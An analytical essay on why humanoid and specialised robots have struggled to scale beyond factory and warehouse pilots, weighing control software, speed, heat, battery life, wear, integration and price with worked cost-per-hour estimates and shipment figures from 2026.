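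Existing robot bodies already handle simple objects fairly quickly. Rivière and Denain put Dyna's napkin folding at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, so their figure implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold is elaborate. They also note that the Chinese battery maker CATL claims human speed and 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, even though the connectors hang on flexible cables.

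When a language model controls a robot, the robot's body has little effect on its speed. Huxiu reports that a single Astra decision takes 18.56 seconds and the work cycle at a BMW loading station takes 37 seconds, so Astra could make just under two decisions per part. Astra once took four hours and $55 to put a pen into a holder. A faster model would remove most of that delay, but a real robot also allows less trial and error than a simulated one. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time make it hard for Astra to raise its success rate by taking more steps.

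## What has limited commercial pilots

Few humanoids work in factories or warehouses yet. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped just over 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 12.8% to manufacturing, and 4.9% to warehousing and logistics. Manufacturing, warehousing and logistics together received about 3,900 robots, some of them probably only for trials.

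The pilots that companies have described publicly are still the best evidence of what goes wrong when a robot has to keep up with a production line. But most of the descriptions come from the robots' makers and tend to leave out what a buyer would most like to know, especially the intervention rate.

### Figure 02 at BMW

BMW tried the humanoid Figure 02 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for several weeks in 2024, and BMW Group (2024) announced the trial as a success. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the much longer deployment that followed in unusual detail. The robot had to take sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place three of them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Each part had to be within 5 mm of its correct position. The line allowed 84 seconds for a full cycle, including 37 for loading.

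Figure reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running and more than 90,000 parts loaded, but it doesn't say how many robots did the work. *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka) and *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant* (Weber, 2026) both refer to a single Figure 02, while Figure writes of "robots" and of tools that made them perform consistently. It seems that only one robot worked at a time, because 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, and Figure says the daily running lasted six months. Several robots may have taken turns.

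These totals also allow a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the required pace. The robot may have been faster than this, because the line may have stopped for other reasons, or Figure may have counted hours of testing. Figure published the required cycle time but not the one the robot achieved.

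Figure also wanted its robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to finish every shift without a person pausing or resetting them. Assembly Magazine pointed out that the company shared no data on how well the robots did. To meet the accuracy target, a robot has to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time. Even then, it would load the fixture wrongly about four times in a ten-hour shift at full pace, and to meet the other target it would have to correct those mistakes without help.

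Figure is more open about hardware. The forearm failed most often. It has to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space and get rid of the heat. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the cables that moved with the wrist, and connected each motor controller directly to the main computer. The redesign suggests that the board or cables were what failed, though Figure doesn't say so outright. The company reports "minimal hardware failures" overall but doesn't say how often the forearm failed.

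The robot's legs apparently held up. Figure estimates that it walked more than 200 miles in 1.2 million steps, which comes to about 40 steps and 11 meters per cycle. Wheels would probably have worked on the factory floor too.

Figure then retired the Figure 02 fleet, and BMW gave Figure 03 a different job instead of adding robots to the first one. Neither company explains that choice. One possible reason is the work required to set up each station. According to Figure's timeline, about four months passed between the first tests at the plant and full deployment. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but a carmaker could not spend four months on each of hundreds of stations.

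### Sorting parts at BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Figure 03's new job is in logistics. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order the assembly workers will need them. A small automated train or a mobile robot then takes the trolley to the line. Torka says this job is common in car plants and could be scaled up, but gives no performance figures.

Apollo 2 did almost the same job in the trial at Mercedes-Benz, so two carmakers with different suppliers chose this task. It suits a robot because the parts are rigid, the workplace stays the same, and a trolley can be filled somewhat ahead of time, whereas a welding fixture has to be loaded in 37 seconds. However, a mistake is easy to miss until an assembly worker reaches for a part and finds the wrong one.

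Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used one model to keep track of the overall task and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to control the arms and the five-fingered hands, which have 22 degrees of freedom. According to 宋, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. This is a modest kind of transfer, since the task stayed the same and only the location changed, but a change of lighting or background alone used to make many robots fail.

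The 96% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as one attempt. Suppose a container holds 20 brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it fills only 44% of containers without a mistake, because $0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$, and someone would need to check every container. If it fills 96% of containers without a mistake, its error rate per bracket is about twenty times lower. It would then place about 99.8% of brackets correctly, which is close to the accuracy that Figure aimed for at BMW.

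Google reported no hardware faults, but it didn't report how long the trial lasted, so we can infer little from this about the durability of a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

### Digit's leg and its enclosure

Agility's Digit has probably done more paid work than most humanoids. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that it has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic containers) for the logistics company GXO, which pays for the robots as a service. The figure deserves some caution because the tracker is marketing for a market-research report. It is also a modest amount of work, since a person moving one tote a minute would move 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, or ten months of 40-hour weeks.

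Agility told Understanding AI that a circuit-board fault in Digit's legs took thousands of steps to appear. Figure 02 took almost 1,000 steps per hour of operation, so a robot that walked as much would take several thousand within a day. A pilot lasting a few weeks should therefore catch faults of this kind, but it would be less likely to catch damage that takes a year to build up.

The fault at Agility, and probably the one at Figure, involved electronics and cables in a limb that bends all day, not the motors or gears that get most of the attention in debates about robot bodies. Better control would not have repaired either fault, but engineers know how to solve this kind of problem, which takes a redesign and several months.

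Safety limits Digit in a different way. For now it works inside an enclosure, which takes up floor space and rules out any job that brings the robot near people. Agility plans to remove the enclosure by having the robot slow down or stop when someone comes too close. Digit could then work in more places, but its output would depend on how many people walk past. If 20 people an hour each stopped it for 30 seconds, it would lose ten minutes of every hour. Perfect software could reduce this loss by predicting where people are going, but Agility would still have to convince an employer or regulator that the robot couldn't fall on anyone.

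### Galbot's pharmacy warehouse

A writer for Understanding AI saw a Galbot robot working in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026. The robot took boxes from a shelf, one at a time, and put them in a chute for delivery workers. Each item took about 40 seconds, a rate of about 90 an hour. Galbot said its newer deployments are twice as fast, which would be about 180 items an hour.

The robot also had to be trained on each new product before it could pick it up, even though the products were boxes, which are about the easiest objects for a robot to handle. The company says training takes five minutes per product. That is negligible for a warehouse that adds one product a day, but training it on 5,000 products would take 417 hours, more than ten weeks of full-time work.

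The hardware is unlikely to be the main reason for either problem, because a box on a shelf is rigid, light and in plain view, and a robot needs little sense of touch to handle it. The published description gives no figures for breakdowns or for how often staff had to help, so it doesn't show whether the robot also had trouble with endurance.

### CATL's connectors

CATL's battery plant, where humanoids reportedly plug in connectors at human speed with 99% reliability, is the most favorable case for today's robot bodies. Rivière and Denain describe a laboratory robot that inserted four kinds of rigid plug without failing, but took 27 seconds for each one. If CATL's figures are right, its robots are doing a harder version of the task, with flexible cables, much faster.

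The job requires precision and some control of force, so it shows that robot hands can do some delicate industrial work. But the result hasn't carried over to similar jobs. Rivière and Denain still list cabling the inside of a PC among the tasks where robots have significant limits, even in the laboratory. CATL's connectors are easy to reach, whereas a PC case is cramped, and a robot would have to route cables through gaps it can barely see into.

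Whether 99% reliability is enough also depends on the buyer. On a line that makes 2,000 connections a day, 20 would fail, and someone would have to find and fix them. That may be acceptable only if an electrical test catches every loose connector before the product leaves the factory. CATL's claim, as the survey reports it, doesn't include the number of robots, how many hours they ran or how often people stepped in.

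### Unitree and UBTech in car plants

Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says that its robots there are limited to simple assembly, are less efficient than people and need retraining for every new task. Gasgoo gives this as the reason they haven't spread. Wang may have a motive to blame software, since his company is known for its hardware. But he also told investors before Unitree's stock-market listing that demand for humanoids was mostly in research, education and entertainment, and that large-scale industrial use would take time. This makes him more believable, because a founder about to sell shares has good reason to say the opposite.

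UBTech, another Chinese humanoid maker, demonstrated its Cruzr robots handling car body parts at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. The audience could see the robots lift and move the parts, but a trade show can't establish what a plant manager needs to know, such as how many parts the robots move in a shift and who resets them.

Robots may be starting to need less retraining. In August 2026, the startup Generalist announced a model that learns a new task from one human demonstration. Days later, Skild said its S1 model can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers the problem of changed backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company. He is less sure that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could manage a backpack with buckles. Even if these models work as announced, doing a task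 correctly 99% of the time for a whole shift is much harder than learning it from one video.

### Tesla's Optimus and Hexagon's thousand robots

Much of the optimism about humanoids in factories is based on plans. Edwards, who expects Tesla to lead the market, gives no figures on what Optimus robots do in its own plants. Tesla's factories would also be an odd test of demand, because a company that makes the robot, runs the factory and wants training data may use Optimus long before an outside customer would pay for it.

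Hexagon has an outside customer, the German supplier Schaeffler. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) interviews Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon's robotics division, about a plan with Schaeffler that could eventually reach 1,000 of Hexagon's Aeon humanoids, more than a third of the number that went to manufacturing worldwide in the first half of 2026. Despite the title, Robert talks about spreading a fleet over several factories.

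He argues that a thousand robots make sense only if each can do several jobs. Demand moves around a factory during the day, and a robot that can both carry and inspect parts can move with it. At BMW, for example, an Aeon picks up a spoiler and takes it to another line about a hundred feet away. Koetsier agrees that ordinary automation is better for a job that always stays in one place.

If Robert is right, transfer matters more to Hexagon than to Figure or Galbot, since a fleet like this saves money only if the robots can change jobs without weeks of training. A robot that crosses a factory floor also can't stay in an enclosure. Aeon moves on wheels, which avoids some of the risk of falling, although Koetsier notes that it can climb stairs, unlike most wheeled robots.

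Hexagon judges its robots mainly by cycle time and human intervention, two of the three measures that Figure used at BMW. It had early trouble with actuators and with combining data from different sensors. The plan shows that a large customer is interested, but not yet that the robots are good enough to justify the full order.

### Why Vulcan and Stretch succeeded

Two non-humanoid robots have got further. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that puts items into the compartments of storage pods and takes them out, at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people can. It works in the warehouses of the clothing company Gap, among others. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

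Neither robot is especially versatile. Vulcan can hardly move from its place, and works in an area that people don't enter. Stretch operates on its own only while it is unloading, and an employee has to bring it to each container. Their tasks suit them for several reasons:

- The workplace hardly changes, and the company can design it around the robot. Amazon chooses the pods, the compartments and the lighting.
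- Each item is a separate job. If Vulcan can't handle one, it calls a person, and the failure doesn't ruin anything that came before.
- There is enough of the same work to keep one machine busy all day.
- The robot's body only has to do one thing well. Stretch needs to be strong, but it doesn't need fingers.

A robot with a body specialized for one task is worth its price only if it always has more of that task to do. This is why specialized robots have succeeded in large warehouses and not in small workshops.

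An improvement of less than one percentage point in reliability can greatly reduce how much human help a robot needs. Suppose a robot handles 300 items an hour. At 99% reliability it needs help three times an hour, and at 99.9% about once every three hours and twenty minutes. If each call takes two minutes, one person could in principle look after ten robots at 99% reliability or a hundred at 99.9%.

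Stretch also complicates Edwards's argument about price. Companies buy it even though Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000, at least as much as the expensive humanoids he considers uneconomic. A high price doesn't rule a robot out if it works faster than a person at a job that is hard on people's backs. The same price is much harder to justify for humanoids that work at half a person's speed, though better software would be one way to do it.

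Amazon runs Vulcan behind a barrier and still finds it useful, though people often treat Digit's enclosure as an embarrassing stopgap. Rules that keep people and robots apart are a serious obstacle for a robot meant to take over a person's job in an existing building, but much less of one in a building that its owner has laid out for machines.

### The limits by type

The table groups the limits that appeared in these deployments. A question mark means the published figures suggest a problem but don't establish it.

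| Limit | Where it appeared | Would perfect software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Apollo 2 (4% failures); CATL (1%) | Mostly |
| Transfer | Galbot (training for each product); Unitree (training for each task) | Yes |
| Speed | Galbot; Unitree; Figure 02 (?) | Mostly, for simple objects |
| Hardware faults | Figure 02's forearm; Digit's leg; Aeon's early actuators | No |
| Safety rules | Digit; Vulcan | Partly |
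| Integration | Figure 02 (about four months of testing); Stretch (an employee moves it) | Partly |
| Price | Humanoids in general, according to Edwards | No, but higher output would make it easier to justify |

Software limits seem to have done more than hardware limits to stop pilots from expanding. Unitree's robots have not spread in car plants because they are slow and need retraining, whereas Figure and Agility both continued after finding hardware faults in their robots. Price is the only limit in the table for which no customer's experience is available. It may still matter, since a pilot rarely has to pay for itself.

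### Which jobs become pilots

Companies choose the tasks for these deployments selectively. According to Understanding AI, they look for tasks that vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for today's AI. The roboticist Chris Paxton observes that a substantial share of humanoid deployments involve moving rigid or nearly rigid objects, turning packages the right way round, packing boxes or folding clothes. The customer's priorities also affect which tasks are chosen. *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, notes that BMW for now uses such robots where work is repetitive or physically demanding.

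Running pilots only on jobs that the software can already manage hides the software's limits. Suppose that, out of 1,000 jobs, today's software can manage 100 and today's hardware can manage 600, and that the two are independent. Robots can then do 60 of the jobs. If companies run pilots only on the 100 jobs that the software can manage, 60 succeed and 40 fail, all because of the hardware. Someone who studied only the pilots would conclude that hardware is the whole problem, even though perfect hardware would raise the number of jobs robots can do from 60 to 100, while perfect software would raise it to 600.

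The numbers are invented, and real pilots do fail because of software, since companies can't predict perfectly what it will manage. But pilots understate software's limits, because companies pick jobs that avoid them. Galbot and Unitree ran into software limits even in jobs picked this way, so the limits are probably much more severe in jobs nobody has tried.

Short pilots have the opposite bias and hide wear. If a robot breaks down at random, with a mean time between failures of $M$ hours, its chance of running for $T$ hours without a fault is

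$$P = e^{-T/M}$$

For $T = 1{,}250$, the running time at BMW, this chance is 5% when $M$ is 417. Even a pilot of that length with no failures would therefore be good evidence only that the robot averages more than about 417 hours between failures, which is three weeks at 20 hours a day, and Figure's pilot did have failures. The formula also assumes that an old robot fails no more often than a new one, which is optimistic because gears, cables and rubber skin wear out. By contrast, the Sawyer robot that Brooks mentions shut down in late 2025 after running in an Oregon factory for 28 times as long as Figure 02 ran at BMW.

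The missing number of robots at BMW matters because several robots may have shared the 1,250 hours, in which case each aged even less. Sharing could also hide overheating, which otherwise shows up quickly. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis says operators of Unitree's G1 now get 5 to 15 minutes of work before it needs a ten-minute rest. A robot with that problem couldn't work a ten-hour shift on a production line, but two or three taking turns might.

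Pilots can also exaggerate hardware problems. Companies build early robots in small numbers and change the design between generations, so some faults disappear before volume production starts. The problem with Figure's forearm may be one of them. But engineers are close at hand during a pilot, which makes both hardware and software problems look smaller than they would to an ordinary customer. In 2024 Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a technology go from its first laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years, because it takes that long to learn how a method fails when the robot is working by itself. Dyna's towel-folding robots look like an exception, but folding towels is one of the most forgiving paid tasks.

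Customers' decisions after a pilot are less distorted evidence than published accounts of it, because by then the customers know the intervention rate and the repair bills. Gap and other companies use Stretch in regular operations. BMW moved to a second generation of Figure's humanoid, which suggests that BMW was satisfied, but it chose a different job for the robot and has not said how many it will use. Unitree's work in car plants is still limited to simple assembly after about two years.

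## Cost, wear, heat and battery life under perfect software

Companies rarely publish the repair bills from their pilots, so anyone who wants to know whether today's robot bodies would pay under perfect control has to estimate it. A convenient measure is the cost of one hour of human work. It equals the robot's yearly cost divided by the hours of human work that it does in a year:

$$c = \frac{(P+I)/Y + M + E}{H\,d\,s}$$

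Here $P$ is the purchase price, $I$ the integration cost and $Y$ the working life in years. $M$ and $E$ are a year's maintenance and electricity. $H$ is the number of hours a year for which the employer has work for the robot, $d$ the duty cycle during those hours, and $s$ the robot's speed compared with a person's. The robot saves money if $c$ is lower than the wage $w$, and it pays for itself after this many years:

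$$T = \frac{P+I}{w\,H\,d\,s - M - E}$$

Binder's $30,000 robot works around the clock, has no other costs and replaces $30 of wages an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours. With a 50% duty cycle and half a person's speed, it needs 4,000 clock hours, or about 24 weeks, and is working for 2,000 of them. If its body wears out in less than 2,000 hours of work, it never pays for itself, however good the software is. That is a modest standard for a machine, since a car averaging 30 miles an hour covers 60,000 miles in 2,000 hours.

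Repairs and integration make the standard harder to meet. Suppose the purchase price is 40% of the cost of an installed robot, as in earlier examples, so that integration adds $45,000. Suppose maintenance costs 15% of the purchase price each year, and the robot draws a kilowatt while it works, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Payback then takes 65 weeks, and the body has to last about 5,400 hours of work. If the employer can use the robot for only one shift, 40 hours a week, payback takes almost seven years.

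Electricity is a minor cost, at about $900 a year for the robot that runs around the clock. The other inputs have a large effect, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

### Heat

*TWIST* (2025) describes a system that lets a person control the whole body of a Unitree G1 by moving their own. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched, so it had to cool between tests. Most of the system's failures came from unreliable hardware. This setup is fairly close to the perfect-software case because a person chose the movements, but a trained network turned them into motor commands and may have used more force than necessary.

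Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, report that the original G1 could hold 2 or 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes. It then needed about half an hour to recover, and probably a full hour before returning to real work. The G1 can now carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. On light carrying jobs it then cools for 5 to 10 minutes, which they count as a duty cycle of 50–67%.

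In an interview with Schneider later that month, in *The Robots Are Here*, Knuhtsen gave a less favorable estimate of 5 minutes of work per 10 minutes of rest, or at best 10 minutes of work per 10 to 15 of rest, a duty cycle of 33–50%. The later report of 5 to 15 minutes of work per 10 of rest implies 33–60%. Knuhtsen said the duty cycle varies by task. The 50% in the example above is therefore a reasonable guess for a G1 that carries light boxes, but too high for strenuous work.

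Better software would help here, although it can't make the load lighter. The G1 can hold 5 kilograms with its arms stretched out for only about a minute. A controller that keeps the load close to the body gets at least ten times the endurance from the same motors. Because a motor's heat rises with the square of its force, movements that need 20% less force produce 36% less heat. If heat is the only limit and the robot sheds it at a steady rate, this reduction would raise a 50% duty cycle to 78%.

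Better hardware has also helped. Unitree added active cooling around the pelvis in October 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the company also smoothed the motors' magnetic pull and packed in more copper, both of which reduce heat, but they had no access to its test data. By Knuhtsen's figures, the duty cycle rose from about 10% to roughly 50% in one or two years.

Overheating is probably a general problem among humanoids, though Understanding AI leaves open whether it is mainly a problem with Unitree, which builds cheaply and whose robots researchers know best. Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues report in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (2026) that heat build-up and wear significantly affected the typical two-legged humanoids they tested, but they don't name the models. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), one trial of a humanoid stacking boxes ended when the robot reset itself because its motors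 were too hot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends that employers plan workstations around robots' cooldown periods as well as people's breaks.

### Batteries

Current humanoids run for about two to four hours on a charge, according to Bezold and colleagues. The working time lost depends on how long charging takes. Agility's Digit works two hours for every hour it charges, a duty cycle of 67%. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility wants the next version to work more than 20 hours a day, which requires more than five hours of work per hour of charging.

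Charging speed trades off against the battery's lifetime and capacity. A robot that operates around the clock, running for 3 hours and then charging for 1.5, goes through more than five cycles a day, or almost 2,000 a year. Its battery will probably need replacing before the rest of the body wears out.

Swapping batteries avoids the wait. UBTech's Walker humanoid changes its own battery, and if a swap took five minutes every three hours, the robot would lose less than 3% of its time. Bezold and colleagues call swapping economically challenging, although batteries are only a small part of the cost in their own model. Spare packs therefore can't be a large expense compared with the robot, but the swapping equipment may be.

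They put more hope in solid-state batteries, which could store over 500 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 200 today. With a battery of the same weight, a robot would run for 5 to 10 hours, as long as many work shifts. Production cost is still an obstacle.

A robot can charge while it cools, so downtime from heat and battery limits can overlap. Suppose it needs an hour of cooling and half an hour of charging for every hour of work. If it does one after the other, its duty cycle is 40%. If it does both at once, its duty cycle is 50%, and a better battery would not increase its output. So heat, rather than the battery, may well limit the output of today's G1.

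### Wear and failures

Companies have published almost no measured failure rates for humanoids. Agility says its Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but readers can't calculate a mean time between failures without the number of failures. Research papers don't supply these rates either. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that trial counts from two well-known humanoid systems do not describe how either would perform over a working shift.

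Precise figures do circulate. The website Robots In Life gives an estimated mean time between failures of 1,500 hours for actuators, 2,200 for sensors, 3,000 for batteries, 8,000 for the frame and 800 for software. Another of its pages gives 1,000 to 5,000 hours for a whole humanoid and more than 100,000 for an industrial arm. None of these numbers has a traceable source, and they contradict each other. If a fault in any part stops the robot, the failure rates add:

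$$\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{1500}+\frac{1}{2200}+\frac{1}{3000}+\frac{1}{8000} \approx \frac{1}{353}$$

The robot would then fail every 353 hours, about a third of the site's lowest figure. Even with perfect software, the other four parts would still cause a failure every 633 hours. These figures are not a sound basis for a forecast.

*System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports measurements from a much simpler robot. In a small sample of 20 failures, 11 came from hardware, such as a gripper that didn't close the same way each time, and 9 from perception or reasoning. Hardware errors became noticeably more common after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous running, well before the end of an eight-hour shift. The researchers measured running time within a single day, so the cause may have been heat or drifting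 calibration, which a rest can fix, more than permanent wear.

Without good data, it is still possible to work out how bad the failure rate would have to be to matter. Let each repair cost $r$, and let $e$ be the cost of electricity for an hour of work. Each hour of work saves $sw - e$, so if the owner pays for repairs one at a time, the robot never pays for itself when its mean time between failures is below

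$$\frac{r}{s\,w - e}$$

With repairs at $1,000 each and a robot at half human speed, that is about 68 hours. A pilot as long as Figure's, even with no failures, could barely rule out a failure every 417 hours. A robot that failed that often would need about ten repairs a year, which would raise its payback time from 65 weeks to 72. If each repair took a full day, the robot would also be out of service about 3% of the time. Failures are therefore expensive mainly if they happen every few days or if the broken part costs much more than $1,000.

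### Hands and other parts

The hand is the part most likely to cost that much. Bezold and colleagues, who work at Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, built a cost model from the prices a European buyer would pay in 2026 for small quantities of each component. It covers the sensors, motors, gears, structure, battery and hands, but leaves out assembly, software and the savings from mass production. They urge European manufacturers to invest in these components, which gives them some reason to stress hardware's importance.

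Hands are the largest single cost in the model. The most sophisticated ones, with about 24 degrees of freedom, easily cost more than $70,000. Cheaper hands typically don't last enough cycles for industrial work. Cheap motors and gears can move a demonstration robot but aren't good enough for real use, and high-quality ones cost up to ten times as much.

A robot working at half human speed replaces $15 of wages per hour, so hands that cost $70,000 would have to last almost 4,700 hours to pay for themselves. A hand that closes once every ten seconds would make 1.7 million grasps in that time.

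Prices for whole robots vary widely. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the G1's price at $27,300 before tax and the cost of its parts at $8,976. The robot is small, Unitree makes its own motors and gearboxes in China, and the boxes it carries don't require elaborate fingers. Agility's filing for its stock-market listing puts Digit's price at about $200,000, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Sankar (2026) puts the cost of Digit's parts at about $150,000 in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the same filing.

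Binder's example needs a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock. The G1 roughly matches the price but spends perhaps half its time cooling. Digit can work longer but costs almost seven times as much. No company has yet shown a humanoid that meets both requirements, although prices should fall as production grows.

Integration costs are just as uncertain. Agility charges $20,000 to deploy a Digit that a customer has bought, a tenth of the purchase price. That fee probably excludes the customer's own spending, such as on changing the layout. IIoT World reports that AgiBot's G2 took only 36 hours to integrate into an electronics production line, where it loads tablets into test stations. The cost may therefore be falling for such jobs.

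### The cost of an hour under perfect software

The table applies the formula to four cases with no operator or supervisor. It assumes that all the robots work at half human speed. That isn't pessimistic, because simple grippers greatly slowed people down, and perfect software would still have to use the gripper. It is also close to UBTech's figure for today's software. The company said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a person, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

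The G1's two-year life and 15% service contract are assumptions that Knuhtsen and colleagues chose to be conservative. Digit's figures, including its five-year life, come from Agility and are combined with the robot's current charging pattern. The fixed arm costs $30,000, slightly more than the typical price that Rocking Robots' *Humanoid robots gain momentum but hardware costs hold back mass adoption* gives for industrial robots comparable to humanoids. The arm's 95% duty cycle and five-year life are guesses.

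| | G1, cheap integration | G1, costly integration | Digit | Fixed arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $27,300 | $27,300 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Integration | $2,730 | $40,950 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $4,095 | $4,095 | $36,000 (with software) | $3,000 |
| Working life | 2 years | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Duty cycle | 50% | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| **Cost per hour of human work** | | | | |
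| One shift, five days a week | $37 | $74 | $116 | $19 |
| Two shifts, five days a week | $19 | $37 | $58 | $10 |
| Around the clock | $9 | $18 | $28 | $5 |

Compared with a $30-an-hour worker, every one of these robots saves money if it has work around the clock, but only the fixed arm saves money on a single shift. On two shifts, whether the G1 saves money depends on the cost of integration. A G1 that ran around the clock for two years would work for more than 8,700 hours, and there is no public evidence that it would last that long.

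If the robot worked at full human speed, every cost in the table would halve. Matching a person's output is realistic for some jobs. Digit, for example, carries 66 totes an hour between two automated systems, which is enough because a person doing the job would spend much of the time waiting for the next tote. Digit would then cost $29 an hour on two shifts, just under the worker's wage, but $53 if it lasted two years instead of five.

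The robots' working life may be shorter than five years. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots placed with customers, by $2.8 million in 2025. Agility didn't specify in the filing which equipment lost value, but Sankar thinks the company wrote off older robots early. They may have become outdated rather than worn out, which is a normal risk when each generation is much better than the last, but either way the owner gets fewer years of use from them.

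Agility also rents Digit for $8,500 a month. Sankar compares that with warehouse labor at $24 to $28 an hour and finds that the robot breaks even at 300 to 350 operating hours a month, which he equates with two shifts. That assumes Digit works throughout both shifts. If it spends a third of its time charging, 330 hours of work take 495 hours, which is nearly three shifts a day, five days a week.

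### What better software would and wouldn't change

The table already includes the largest saving from perfect software, which is not needing a human operator. If a robot works at half human speed, a full-time operator paid $30 an hour would add $60 to the cost of each hour's worth of human work, more than the robot itself costs in most of the table. Knuhtsen and colleagues still calculate that a fully teleoperated G1 on two shifts costs less than $30 an hour, because they treat the G1 as equal to Digit on the tote job, and remote control reduces output only slightly on a job that slow.

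Speed comes next, because a faster robot spreads the same costs over more work. Raising its speed from half to two-thirds of a person's lowers each figure in the table by a quarter. Better software would also make integration cheaper, because engineers would spend less time training and testing the robot at each station. Someone would still have to install chargers and safety equipment.

The effect of perfect software on wear is harder to estimate. Gentler movements put less strain on gears and cause fewer falls. Bezold and colleagues found that mechanical wear noticeably reduced their robots' precision, but the experiments with stretched surgical cables showed that a robot that corrects itself by camera can tolerate some loss of precision. A worn joint might therefore remain useful for longer. But software can't prevent cables from fatiguing or seals from degrading, both of which *Humanoid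 Factors* lists among the limits on long operation. It also can't put more energy into a battery or make a cheap hand last as long as an expensive one.

### Wheels and fixed arms

Several of these limits come from the decision to build a robot that carries its own power supply, electronics and cooling. A fixed factory arm needs no battery, and Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, explains that it can also draw power through thick copper cables, keep its motor electronics in a separate cabinet and use as much cooling equipment as it needs. A humanoid has to fit all this into its limbs and use energy to move it. Friedrich's company sells chips for robot joints, so he has an interest in the problem, but the physics is simple. He notes that designers are moving from 12 volts to 48, which, for the same power, cuts the current to a quarter and the heat lost in the wiring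 to a sixteenth.

A wheeled robot still needs a battery, but it can carry a heavier one than a humanoid can. Its wheels hold it up without effort, so it avoids the crouching that overheated the G1's legs. Its arms heat up just as much as a humanoid's when they hold a box away from the body. AgiBot's wheeled G2 reportedly succeeds more than 99.9% of the time on its production line. IIoT World reports a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds and an output of 310 units an hour. One robot handling one unit per cycle would manage only about 185 an hour, so either it handles more than one unit per cycle or the output includes more than one robot.

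The fixed arm's advantage in the table depends on having enough work within reach. If an arm has work for only a quarter of a single shift, its cost per hour of human work rises from $19 to $73, about the same as a G1 that is expensive to integrate but has a full shift of work. An employer with many small jobs in different parts of a building could do better with the humanoid, even though it overheats and wears out sooner.

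## How fast robots could be built and put to work

Even a robot that quickly earned back its price would be scarce at first, because companies have to build it and customers have to install it. Humanoids are the easiest kind to count. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that manufacturers shipped 16,500 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 347% more than a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, UBTech and Unitree, shipped about 84% of them. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports a separate count by Counterpoint Research of over 16,000 for the quarter and over 38,000 for the year so far. The research firm Omdia counted a little over 13,000 in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

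Estimates for the first half of 2026 agree less well. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, and *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026), using IDC data, gives nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies claim more for Chinese makers alone. One counted over 30,000 (*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, ChinaTechNews, 2026) and another over 40,000 (*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, Tao and Zhang, 2026). The counters probably define "humanoid" differently, and nobody audits the figures. But at the recent growth rate shipments double in less than six months, so a twofold disagreement hardly affects a forecast that covers many years.

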